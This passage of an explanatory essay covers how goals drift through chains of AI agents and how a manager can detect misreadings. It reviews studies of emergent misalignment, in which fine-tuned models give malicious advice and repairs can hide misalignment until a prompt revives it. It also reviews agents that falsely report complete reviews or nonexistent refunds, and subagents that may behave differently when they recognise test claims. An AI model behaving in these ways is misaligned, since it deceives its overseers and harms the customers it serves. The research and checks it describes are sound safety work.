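Some repetition is inevitable here, because greedy decoding gives practically the same reply whenever it receives the same sentence. Once a sentence recurs, the chain keeps repeating the same loop. The experiment shows how quickly this happens. It also shows a danger, because the second model dropped the word "we" at the first step and the word never reappeared in its loop.

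When Geng and colleagues extended the sampled chains to 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini, the average chain produced between 104 and 163 different sentences, depending on the source of the text. About two-thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps, but a typical chain kept returning to a core of about ten.

These counts treat two sentences as the same only if they match character for character. A chain could therefore keep rewording one refund policy harmlessly, or settle into a loop after the policy had changed. Researchers have to measure separately whether the meaning survives.

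Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated documents into another language and back 100 times and checked how many of the original facts remained. On average, the facts disappeared gradually. With news articles and Llama-3.1-8B, facts were lost about 4.5 times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Making the sampling less random and the instructions stricter reduced the loss.

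One translation chain began with a lorry driver who received a fine after his load fell and wrote off a £50,000 car. By the tenth round trip through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. The average score for a set of documents can fall smoothly even when a single change of meaning, such as from a fine to compensation, is abrupt. Every version was a fluent sentence, so a check for well-formed text alone would have passed them all.

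### An attractor in the wrong place

A state towards which repeated processing tends, wherever it starts, is called an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors by passing 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls. They scored each text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line to the results:

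final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

If *s* is 0, every chain ends at a score of *I*, whatever the original text was like. If *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, every chain ends at the score it started with. If *s* is between 0 and 1, the attractor is *I*/(1 − *s*), the score that the line leaves unchanged, and it is stronger the closer *s* is to 0.

Suppose someone scores refund policies for generosity, from 0 (refuse everyone) to 1 (pay everyone), and finds that a chain of agents has *I* = 0.24 and *s* = 0.2, which puts the attractor at 0.3. An owner who wants a policy of 0.3 gets it, even if the first brief is slightly wrong, but an owner who wants 0.9 gets 0.42. The chain creates a large error for the second owner because an attractor corrects errors only if it lies at the intended meaning.

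Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors when the instructions were more open-ended. Chains told to continue a text or take inspiration from it showed more attraction than chains told to rephrase it. A manager that tells subagents to adapt a brief as they see fit therefore probably gives the model's own tendencies more influence than one that asks for a faithful restatement. The study also found that toxicity had stronger attractors than length, and that fine-tuning (further training of a trained model, usually on a small dataset) could move an attractor or change its strength.

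A chain that corrects errors needs at least two attractors, one at each valid meaning, as von Neumann's restoring organs do. A graph of final scores against initial scores would then look like a staircase, with a flat step around each valid value and a jump between steps.

A straight line fitted to chains' starting and ending scores can't show whether the scores shift in steps. Suppose every chain that starts below 0.5 ends at 0 and every chain that starts above 0.5 ends at 1. If the starting scores are evenly spread, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.5, and the formula puts the attractor at 0.5, the one value that all the chains move away from. The telephone-game experiments are good evidence that models pull text in particular directions, but their main measure couldn't have detected a set of separate codewords.

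### Emergent misalignment

An agent also brings its own values to a brief, and fine-tuning can change these more widely than the training data would suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

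*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out what had changed inside the model, these OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked out the features that became more active after the harmful training, then added or subtracted each one while the model answered questions. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave,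 and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers could also distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by the change in this feature's activity.

Just 120 or so examples of secure code reduced the model's measured misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Correct examples train the model towards good behaviour, so its quick recovery doesn't show that it has two stable states and that a small push moves it from one to the other. The recovery was also incomplete, as some other kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original levels after 180 training steps. Nadaf points to later work in which repairs hid misalignment until a particular prompt brought it back.

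Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Misaligned answers appeared only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still scored zero on the behavioural test. The model's answers seem to change at a threshold, but its internal activity started to change well before that.

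### Choosing a character

Researchers at Anthropic have proposed an explanation called the persona selection model. According to this hypothesis, a language model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Further training examples act as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but someone who writes the same code for a security course may be decent.

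Selecting a character differs from selecting a codeword because the hypothesis concerns probabilities, which can change by any amount. Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than reckless, and that each bad example is twice as likely to come from a reckless assistant. The probability of recklessness is then 7% after three examples, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. Each example adds the same amount of evidence, yet most of the change happens between the third and the tenth. A fairly sudden change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a model has separate states.

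### Adding the persona in doses

Nadaf tested a related idea on Qwen2.5-14B. He gave the model the same written answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as careful, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences from four unrelated subjects pointed in much the same few directions, which together form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace. This subspace was present before any harmful training.

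When Nadaf removed this subspace from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5%. He then added the subspace to the original model, which had never received harmful training. As he increased the dose, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random direction of equal strength had no effect.

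Two quite different changes could produce these intermediate rates, which look like a continuum. Each rate is the share of answers that an AI judge scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls in equal steps from 75 to 60, 45 and 30, the share below 30 is about 0.1%, 2%, 16% and 50%, much like Nadaf's figures. The figures would also fit a model whose answers all scored either 90 or 10, if a higher dose made a 10 more likely.

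Another of Nadaf's results suggests that intermediate answers are common, at least in the model with harmful training. Its average alignment score was 34, but only 27.7% of its answers counted as misaligned. Even if those all scored zero, the other answers averaged only about 47. After one version of the removal, the average across all answers was 92. The harmful training seems to have made most answers somewhat bad, which would be hard to explain if the model were switching between a good persona and an evil one.

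The drop to 0.0% is hard to interpret because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. The model may have lost the ability to play a bad character at all. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All these results come from one model.

The method of correction matters as well. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found in a related group of models that misalignment fell when they prevented fine-tuning from changing a model along a persona direction. According to Nadaf, when they instead pushed a model away from that direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. The training apparently compensated for the push. Anyone correcting an agent's values by pushing them the other way should therefore measure the result.

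### How far the harm spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that how harmfully a model answers after harmful training depends heavily on the question. If the training simply replaced one persona with another, the new persona should appear whatever the question. They measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. After training, the prompts closest to that data tended to get the most harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

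That correlation uses the average scores of groups of up to 20 prompts. Averaging can hide steps, because a group in which half the prompts have switched completely has the same average as one in which every prompt has shifted halfway. The correlation supports gradual spread from one kind of question to another, but it is weaker evidence about what happens on a single question.

Li and colleagues also compared harmful training with an instruction to act as an evil character. The instruction produced almost no correlation between distance and harm on average, which they take as evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between the four models. It was −0.66 for one, about the same as after harmful training, and +0.69 for another. They have stronger evidence from one model, in which they removed an internal direction associated with misalignment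 caused by training on insecure code. They expected this to reduce misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice, but the share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. If all harmful training led to the same misaligned state, correcting for one kind should at least not have made another worse.

Small changes to a prompt also had large effects. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which left their meaning practically unchanged. The average harm score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 depending on the tokens. If the model's state worked as a codeword, such small changes would have little effect. The variation could mean that the questions lie near a boundary between two states, or that harmfulness changes steeply but continuously. Either way, the model has little protection against small errors in a prompt.

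Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment rose smoothly during training as the model got better at reproducing the harmful data. They also trained one model on risky financial advice with several different learning schedules, hoping that some runs would learn the advice equally well but stay better aligned elsewhere, but none did so to a meaningful degree. If the model had separate stable states, some runs might have ended in a different one, although the schedules may have been too similar to reach it.

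A more direct test for separate states is to train a model one way and then back again. Systems with two stable states often show hysteresis, meaning that their state depends on their history as well as on present conditions. A light switch pressed halfway, for example, stays in whichever position it started. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. At first the results looked like hysteresis. About 40 safe examples restored the model, and it then resisted the second round of harmful training.

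The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid restoration largely disappeared, and the second round of harmful training misaligned the model again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had treated as the sign of a phase transition. The turn appeared in the first round of training but not in the later ones, and it didn't consistently match changes in behaviour. Nadaf points out that the length difference came from safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, so their result doesn't overturn the quick restoration that Wang and colleagues reported. It does remove what would have been the best evidence for hysteresis.

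### Personas that don't hold together

Even the idea of a single misaligned persona may be too simple. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of one model, each on a different kind of harmful data. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which one it resembled. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, though they also gave harmful answers. The legal version gave a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts on 92% of the test questions.

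The models had to choose between two descriptions, with no option in between, so the split between nearly 100% and exactly 0% may not reflect two separate states. When Weckauff and colleagues had the models rate themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three versions that always chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. On this scale, their self-descriptions had moved part of the way.

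A preliminary analysis also found that harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to nearly independent directions in the models' internal activity. A screening agent could therefore reject claims from customers who are owed money and still describe itself as aligned. A manager would learn more by giving it test claims than by asking about its values.

A model's values can differ in more ways than these two. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models across thirteen harmful datasets, shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. A single score can't distinguish them, just as a count of wrong refunds wouldn't show whether an agent was too strict about receipts or about deadlines.

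In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values in 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, using a scale from 0 to 5. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code raised the share of answers that were 0 or 5 from 19% to 73%. Training on secure code raised it to 48%, so part of the change came from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

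After insecure-code training, GPT-4o's answers became less repeatable, even though their all-or-nothing pattern might seem closer to a digital code. When Costa and Vicente asked the same question in the same role ten times, the original model never gave answers four or more points apart. The insecure-code version did so for 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and question, compared with two for the secure-code version. That is under 4% of the combinations, but a digital code has to be repeatable, because a memory cell that always reads 0 or 1 is of little use if the reading changes from one moment to the next.

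In the one model whose internal activity was examined, the differences between roles also occupied fewer dimensions after harmful training, about 10% fewer in the final layer. In coding-theory terms, the states had probably become harder to tell apart. The reduction is modest and comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence at best.

### A measurement that would decide

On balance, the evidence suggests that models' goals shift by degrees. The best evidence for separate states is that one feature distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones and that a small amount of good data made the misaligned models aligned again, but neither finding rules out gradual change. The gradual effects of dose, distance and training are harder to explain if a model has only a few possible states, and several of the apparent steps came from tests that allowed only two outcomes. For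 now, people who build delegation chains shouldn't rely on the models to correct a slightly altered goal on their own.

Researchers could learn more from the data they already collect by publishing every score along with the share below a cut-off. They would need many answers to the same question at each of several doses. If the model has two states, the scores should form two clusters at every dose, and changing the dose should change only how many answers fall in each. If the model shifts by degrees, the scores should form a single cluster that moves as the dose changes.

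Besides two clusters, error correction requires the model to return to a cluster after a small disturbance. To test this, researchers could add Nadaf's persona subspace while a model writes the first half of a long answer, stop adding it, and score the two halves separately. They could repeat this at about 20 doses and plot the second score against the first. Separate states would produce a staircase, because small disturbances would fade and large ones would persist. A continuum would produce a steady slope. If the second half always returned to the same score, the model would have a single attractor, which would help only a principal who wanted the values at that point.

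The second half of the answer builds on the first, so a disturbance could persist through the text as well as through the model's internal state. This is an advantage for studying delegation chains, because agents in a chain also work from text that they and other agents have written. The shop's owner could run a version of the test without access to the model's internals. The owner would write 20 briefs ranging from very strict to very generous, run each through the usual chain of agents, and count how many test claims the last agent pays.

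## Detect a misreading without knowing the whole objective

Models probably won't restore a slightly altered goal by themselves, so someone in the chain has to notice the change. The manager is well placed to do this, but without a copy of the true objective it can only look for signs of failure.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) works out when such signs are enough. In its model, every message arrives intact, but the receiver may not understand it. Coding theory, by contrast, assumes that sender and receiver already agree on what each codeword means.

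### User, server and referee

The model has three parties. A user wants something done, a server may be able to help, and the world is everything else. In each round, every party reads its incoming messages, updates its internal state and sends new messages, following a rule called its strategy. In the refund example, the user is the manager, the server is a subagent, and the world includes the customers, the couriers and the shop's bank account.

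Formally, a goal consists of a description of how the world can behave and a referee, which looks at the sequence of the world's states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The user's success therefore depends only on what happens in the world. The referee is hypothetical, and the user learns its verdict only if information about it happens to reach the user from the world. For the shop, the referee would be an owner who knew where every parcel was and had thought about every case. A manager and a subagent could agree completely about the word "proof" and still fail by this standard.

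Most of the results concern goals that repeat, such as deciding one refund claim after another. At each moment the referee's provisional verdict is 1, 0 or undecided. The run succeeds if the verdict is 0 only finitely many times and never stays undecided forever. A user can therefore get some early claims wrong while it learns how to deal with the server, as long as the mistakes eventually stop. A user and server achieve a goal robustly if they succeed from any starting state, including one left by an earlier attempt.

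### Safe and viable sensing

The user can't see the verdict, so it needs a sensing function as a substitute. This function takes what the user has observed and returns 1 if the work seems to be going well and 0 if it doesn't. The function is safe if, with probability 1, it returns 0 infinitely often whenever the run fails. It is viable with a particular server if, with probability 1, it returns 0 only finitely often when the user works with that server.

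Neither condition is enough alone, because an alarm that always rings is safe and one that never rings is viable. Together they guarantee success, because a viable alarm eventually goes quiet and a safe one does not go quiet if the run is failing. A stronger version sets a limit of *B* rounds. Unless the run recovers, a failure must trigger the alarm within *B* rounds with probability at least 2/3. With a suitable server, the alarm must stay quiet after *B* rounds with the same probability.

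Suppose the courier publishes a list of lost parcels every Friday, and an alarm alerts the manager when the list includes a customer whom the subagent refused to pay. This alarm is viable because a subagent that pays every customer on the list never sets it off. But it isn't safe, because the courier may never notice that a parcel is missing, and a subagent that pays everyone also never sets it off, even though the owner asked for lower refund losses. The manager also needs a signal for wrong payments, such as a posting receipt that the post office can't trace.

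*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008), an early version of the theory, distinguishes meta-goals from syntactic goals, and a user can achieve one without the other. A meta-goal is what the user wishes for, which may depend on facts the user can't observe. A syntactic goal is one the user can check from its own observations. "Refuse nobody who is owed money" is a meta-goal, and "no refused customer appears on Friday's list" is a syntactic goal. The theory can only help the manager pursue goals that the manager can check.

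### Trying one brief after another

Goldreich and colleagues illustrate the method with two printers. One prints each 0 or 1 as it receives it, and the other prints the opposite. Each printer works perfectly for a user who knows which one it is. Without feedback, no single strategy works for both. If the user gets feedback from the world on whether the last character came out correctly, they can treat the printer as the first kind and switch to treating it as the second if the output is wrong.

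The general procedure starts from a list of strategies, each with its own sensing function and time limit. The user follows the first strategy and ignores alarms from its sensing function until the time limit has passed, because early alarms may reflect damage from before the strategy started. After that, the user moves to the next strategy as soon as an alarm rings.

The manager's list consists of briefs to try. In the first, the manager asks for "proof of return". The subagent takes this to mean a warehouse scan and refuses the kettle customer, who appears on Friday's list. The manager then tries a brief that tells the subagent to accept a warehouse scan, a posting receipt or a courier's confirmation. It can do this without finding out what the subagent thought "proof" meant.

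This procedure works because the user never abandons a strategy that suits the server, since viability keeps the alarm quiet after the time limit. The user also never gets stuck with a strategy that fails, because safety ensures that the alarm rings. If the alarm is reliable only two-thirds of the time, it may ring during a good strategy, so the user keeps retrying earlier strategies, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

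The theorem applies to any class of servers. If the list contains, for each server, a strategy whose sensing function is viable with that server and safe with every server in the class, then one strategy achieves the goal with all of them. Each sensing function therefore has to stop reporting failure with only one kind of subagent, but it has to detect failures with every kind the manager might meet.

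If the class of helpful servers is wide enough, an alarm that is safe with all of them must be safe with every server, including hostile ones. Suppose a hostile server can fool the alarm. Someone could build a second server that behaves the same way when it receives short messages, but gives real help to anyone who starts each message with a long string of padding. The second server counts as helpful because some user could succeed with it, yet it fools an ordinary user's alarm just as the first one does. A manager that takes subagents from many suppliers therefore can't use a check that assumes the subagents are trying to help.

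### The cost of the search

If the sensing functions are fully reliable and the *i*-th strategy on the list is the one that works, Goldreich and colleagues prove that the number of errors is at most

2*B*ᵢ + 4(*B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₋₁),

where *B*ⱼ is the time limit for strategy *j*. If every time limit is ten claims and the fourth brief is the right one, the subagent decides at most 140 claims wrongly.

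The total number of errors grows with the position of the right strategy on the list, and some of this growth is unavoidable. Goldreich and colleagues consider servers that ignore every message unless it begins with a password. If the referee always gives a verdict, then for any user there is some ℓ-bit password that leads to an average of at least 2^(ℓ−2) errors. For a 20-bit password, that is 262,144. Subagents don't usually require passwords, but a brief that leaves 20 independent yes-or-no questions open has about a million possible readings. Trying them in turn would be impractical, and Goldreich and colleagues don't recommend using their procedure as it stands.

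One remedy is to try likely strategies first. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) supposes that a server's designer assigns probabilities to different kinds of user, and that the user guesses those probabilities. If the designer assigns 20%, 50% and 30% to three ways of phrasing a request, and the user guesses 60%, 30% and 10%, the overlap is the sum of the smaller figure in each pair, 20 + 30 + 10 = 60%. The time to reach the goal grows only polynomially as the overlap shrinks. Two language models that learned from similar text probably have a large overlap on ordinary requests, which would explain why a manager's first brief so often works. The overlap is likely to be smaller when an owner wants something unusual.

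### Goals with only one attempt

A repeated goal doesn't always require sensing. If a session succeeds whenever the right message arrives at least once, and extra messages do no harm, the user can try many strategies in every session. For example, a shop that doesn't know a customer's language can send a notice in five languages. The shop can't handle refunds this way, because a manager that applied every reading in turn would pay almost everyone.

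Sensing is indispensable for a one-shot goal, which the user must achieve in a single session. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, a short survey of the theory, Juba states that a strategy that works with every server in a given set exists if and only if some sensing function is safe for the whole set and viable with each server in it. If such a sensing function exists, the user can succeed by trying strategies in turn. Conversely, a user that reliably succeeds has to decide when to stop, and if it stops only when it has achieved the goal, that decision is itself a safe and viable sensing function.

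A late alarm is also no help with a one-shot goal. If the user has failed by the time it stops, the sensing function must have only a negligible chance of returning 1. Suppose the owner wants to email a new refund policy to 5,000 customers. The manager has to find any misreading before a subagent sends the emails, so Friday's list would come too late.

An agent can also seek out the signal. Juba describes a user who controls a warehouse robot and can't see where it delivers the goods. The sensing is still good enough if the user can move whatever blocks the view or get another robot to confirm the delivery. Likewise, the manager could ask the courier about the kettle before allowing a refusal.

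### The subagent's own report

The easiest signal for a manager to get is a subagent's statement that it has done the job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such statements match the record. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and checked which files each agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had read one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

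In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, they opened more files, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. A manager therefore can't safely rely on these reports to detect problems.

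*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found the same problem in customer service. An airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database contained no such refund. Among failed conversations, agents wrongly announced success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The figure was 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecoms tasks may have differed in other ways, and Advani cautions that more settings with independent checks are needed to establish the cause.

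Asking another model to judge the conversation didn't solve the problem. Advani measured how often a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and none of five models exceeded 65% on the customer-service tasks, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen.

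A manager should therefore read the payment records itself. But the records show only whether the shop paid. They would correctly show that the kettle customer was not paid, and detecting that the refusal was an error requires some information about who is owed money.

### Late verdicts and irreversible steps

Suppose the shop decides 40 disputed claims a week, and the manager learns of a wrong refusal only when the customer's bank reverses the original payment 12 weeks later. Each wrong brief then stays in use for at least 12 weeks. If the fourth brief is the right one, the subagent decides at least 1,440 claims under the three wrong ones. The run still succeeds by the theory's definition because the mistakes eventually stop, but the owner would probably not consider it a success.

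The number of errors depends on how soon the user can see a failure, even if the final verdict arrives much later. With the courier's weekly list, the same search would take three weeks and 120 claims. An early signal that reveals most failures may therefore help the manager more than a perfect one that arrives months later, although the late one can still reveal errors the list misses.

Irreversible steps are a separate problem because the guarantee assumes that a suitable strategy can succeed from any state that earlier strategies leave behind. If the subagent deletes the photographs of receipts for claims it refuses, a better brief can't recover those claims, though it can still save later ones. If the subagent closes the shop's account with its payment provider, no brief can save the later claims either, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

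The theory also counts every error equally, so withholding £20 for a kettle counts the same as paying £50,000 to a fraudster. The owner can make the count more meaningful by limiting the possible loss from each decision. If no claim can cost the shop or a customer more than £50, the 140 errors in the earlier example cost at most £7,000.

Trial runs can reduce the damage further. Goldreich and colleagues consider a user that can start practice sessions and reset the server to its initial state before each one. The user practises on small cases first, so it can usually discover a bad strategy before that strategy causes many real errors. Under certain conditions, the number of real errors has a fixed limit, and practice takes at most a constant fraction of the total time. The manager could do this by giving invented claims to a new copy of the subagent that has no power to pay.

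This guarantee holds only if the server cannot tell practice sessions from real ones. A subagent that recognises an invented claim may treat it more carefully than a real one. A person or program must also judge the subagent's decisions in the practice sessions, and how much that judge needs to know depends on the check.

### Asking the subagent to restate the brief

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can hear any mistake. A manager can likewise ask a subagent to restate its brief, and to check the restatement, the manager needs to know only what it meant by the brief. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents, the brief is a prompt that each subagent interprets through its own persona and context. The paper points out that a correct specification therefore depends on how the manager words the prompt. A restatement gives the manager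 some evidence of how the subagent interpreted the prompt before any work begins.

The value of the check depends on what the manager asks. If the manager asks for a summary, a subagent can reply that it will "require proof of return", which is correct whatever it takes "proof" to mean. Suppose the odds that a subagent has understood are 4 to 1. If 95% of subagents that understood and 60% of those that didn't would give an acceptable summary, a good summary raises the odds only to about 6 to 1. If the manager instead asks what would count as proof, and 90% of those that understood and 10% of those that didn't would give an acceptable answer, a good answer raises the odds to 36 to 1.

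A correct restatement also doesn't ensure correct behaviour. In the menu experiments by Yang and colleagues, models' descriptions of a task didn't always match their work. And because the manager checks the restatement against its own brief, it can't detect a brief that misrepresents what the owner wants.

### Comparing decisions with the principal's

The owner can avoid that limitation by deciding a few claims personally. The manager then gives the same claims to the subagent and compares the answers. The manager doesn't need to know the owner's reasons, or even which rule the owner has in mind. Of the three checks, only this one adds new information about the true objective.

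The number of claims the manager needs depends on how it chooses them. If the subagent disagrees with the owner on 5% of all claims, the chance that it agrees on all 20 randomly chosen claims is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The manager would need 59 random claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. Claims chosen to separate known readings, as in the five-case code, need far fewer decisions but may not reveal a reading that nobody listed. Using some of each would be sensible.

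### Testing relations between answers

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. In 1998, T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which requires knowing only how the outputs for different inputs should be related. For example, an engineer may not know the sine of some number *x*, but sin(π − *x*) must equal sin *x*. If the program gives different results for the two inputs, at least one result is wrong.

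The same approach works for AI models. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied it to tasks where the right answer is hard to establish. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve in some years and worsen in others, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

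The manager can test several relations on refund claims. Changing the customer's name shouldn't change the decision. If the subagent pays a claim on day 25, it should pay the same claim on day 10. Extra evidence should never turn a payment into a refusal.

We can calculate how many policies the last relation rules out. Suppose a claim can have any combination of three kinds of evidence: a warehouse scan, a posting receipt and a courier's confirmation. That gives eight kinds of claim and 2⁸ = 256 possible policies for paying or refusing them. Only 20 of these never penalise extra evidence. Two of the 20 are "pay everyone" and "refuse everyone", which the manager can exclude by requiring different answers for a claim with no evidence and a claim with all three kinds.

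Eighteen policies remain, including "pay only after a scan" and "pay on either a receipt or a courier's confirmation". The relations rule out many absurd policies but leave the dispute about the kettle unsettled. To single out one policy, the owner would have to decide at least five kinds of claim in the worst case, because four yes-or-no answers have only 16 combinations.

Goldreich and colleagues use a similar check in goal-oriented communication. Their sensing function for hard computations, where the user can't find the answer alone, is a program checker, which tests a program's answer by asking the same program further questions and checking that the answers are consistent. This is safe with any server that has no memory. A server with a memory could choose its later answers to fit an earlier wrong one, but resetting it before each question prevents this. A manager should therefore send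 the two versions of a claim to separate, new copies of the subagent, though copies of the same model may still share a misreading.

The table applies the three checks to four faulty screening agents.

| What the agent does | Restating the brief | Comparing with the owner's decisions | Testing relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes "proof" to mean a warehouse scan | Reveals it if the agent has to define "proof" | Reveals it if a sample claim lacks a scan | Doesn't reveal it |
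| Summarises the policy correctly but refuses photographed receipts | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals it if a sample claim has a photographed receipt | Reveals it if two claims differ only in the photograph |
| Refuses customers who write angrily | Doesn't reveal it | Reveals it if a sample letter is angry | Reveals it if two letters differ only in tone |
| Follows a brief that wrongly excludes lost parcels | Reveals it only if the owner reads the restatement | Reveals it if a sample parcel was lost | Doesn't reveal it |

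### Checks that point to the repair

A receiver can use a parity check on a repetition code to identify which bit to flip, but a user with basic sensing learns only that something is wrong and so has to try strategies one by one. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala calculated how much a more informative signal can shorten this search.

In their example, the user receives *n* bits and has to reply with *n* bits. Each bit of the correct reply depends on whether the number of 1s in some unknown selection of the incoming bits is odd or even. If the user learns only whether the whole reply was right, any method makes at least (2ⁿ − 1)/2 mistakes in the worst case. If the signal also identifies one wrong bit, the user can learn to reply correctly after at most *n*² mistakes. For *n* = 20, these limits are about 524,000 and 400. The second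 limit is lower because the user can learn the rule for each bit separately. Each identified mistake gives the user one equation about the rule for one bit, and 20 equations are enough to determine each rule.

A plain signal of success or failure is sometimes enough. Juba and Vempala show that if the signal is immediate and reliable, the user's task is the same as a standard machine learning problem in which a learner predicts one answer at a time and finds out whether it was right. Suppose the owner's policy gives points for each kind of evidence and pays every claim above a certain total. A manager could learn this policy, and the number of mistakes made along the way would grow only polynomially with the number of kinds of evidence. More complicated policies generally require more informative signals.

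*ScopeAct* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate mobile phones. One agent plans the task and delegates a series of subgoals to another, which chooses the actions on the screen. A program interrupts the work if the same screen keeps appearing, if there is no progress or if something blocks the target. It passes the reason to the planning agent, which revises its instructions. These checks detect when an agent is stuck, but they would miss one that makes smooth progress towards the wrong goal.

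The shop's manager can get similar information by changing one detail at a time. If a subagent pays a claim with an original receipt and refuses the same claim with a photograph, the manager should mention photographs in the next brief. If the two claims also differed in price and date, the manager would know something was wrong but not what to change in the brief.

### Losing the goal or attaching it to the wrong object

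A check on a long task also has to distinguish between two kinds of goal drift, which Arjmandi tried to separate experimentally in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (August 2026). In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the agent is working from, so a screening agent no longer considers whether a customer is owed money. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but attaches it to the wrong object, so it considers whether money is owed but pays the toaster customer because of the kettle customer's receipt.

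Arjmandi studied agents playing puzzle games from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The language models could only make proposals, while an ordinary program decided what to record as true. The agent consulted a stored plan at each step to protect against commitment drift. To protect against binding drift, the program displayed every goal next to the objects it concerned, always in the same place in the prompt.

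Arjmandi then removed each protection in turn. In every condition, the program measured drift by comparing the agent's actions with the plan that the complete system would have followed. Without the stored plan, the abandonment rate rose from 0% to 100%, while the binding error rate stayed at 0%. Removing the display of goals and objects changed neither rate.

The result supports the distinction less strongly than these figures suggest. The program compared the actions of an agent without the stored plan to a plan that agent had never seen, so it isn't surprising that they differed. The difference shows that the agent depended on the stored plan, but not that it had forgotten a goal. The main comparison used one game and three runs per condition, and abandonment could be measured in only two of the three runs without the plan. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so it's unclear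 whether following the plan was useful.

Binding errors stayed at zero because the program, not the model, determined which object each action affected, so the experiment couldn't show binding drift getting worse. At one stage, a bug in the program credited 96 actions in a single run to the wrong objects, which looked like drift until Arjmandi found the cause.

Even so, the design suggests a useful division of labour for the shop. Ordinary software can attach each receipt to a claim number and reject any decision that cites a receipt from another claim. The subagent then has to correct the reference, but its brief doesn't need to change. If the references are right but the subagent has stopped paying customers who are owed money, the manager should send the brief again.

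## Keep an outside reference for errors that internal checks miss

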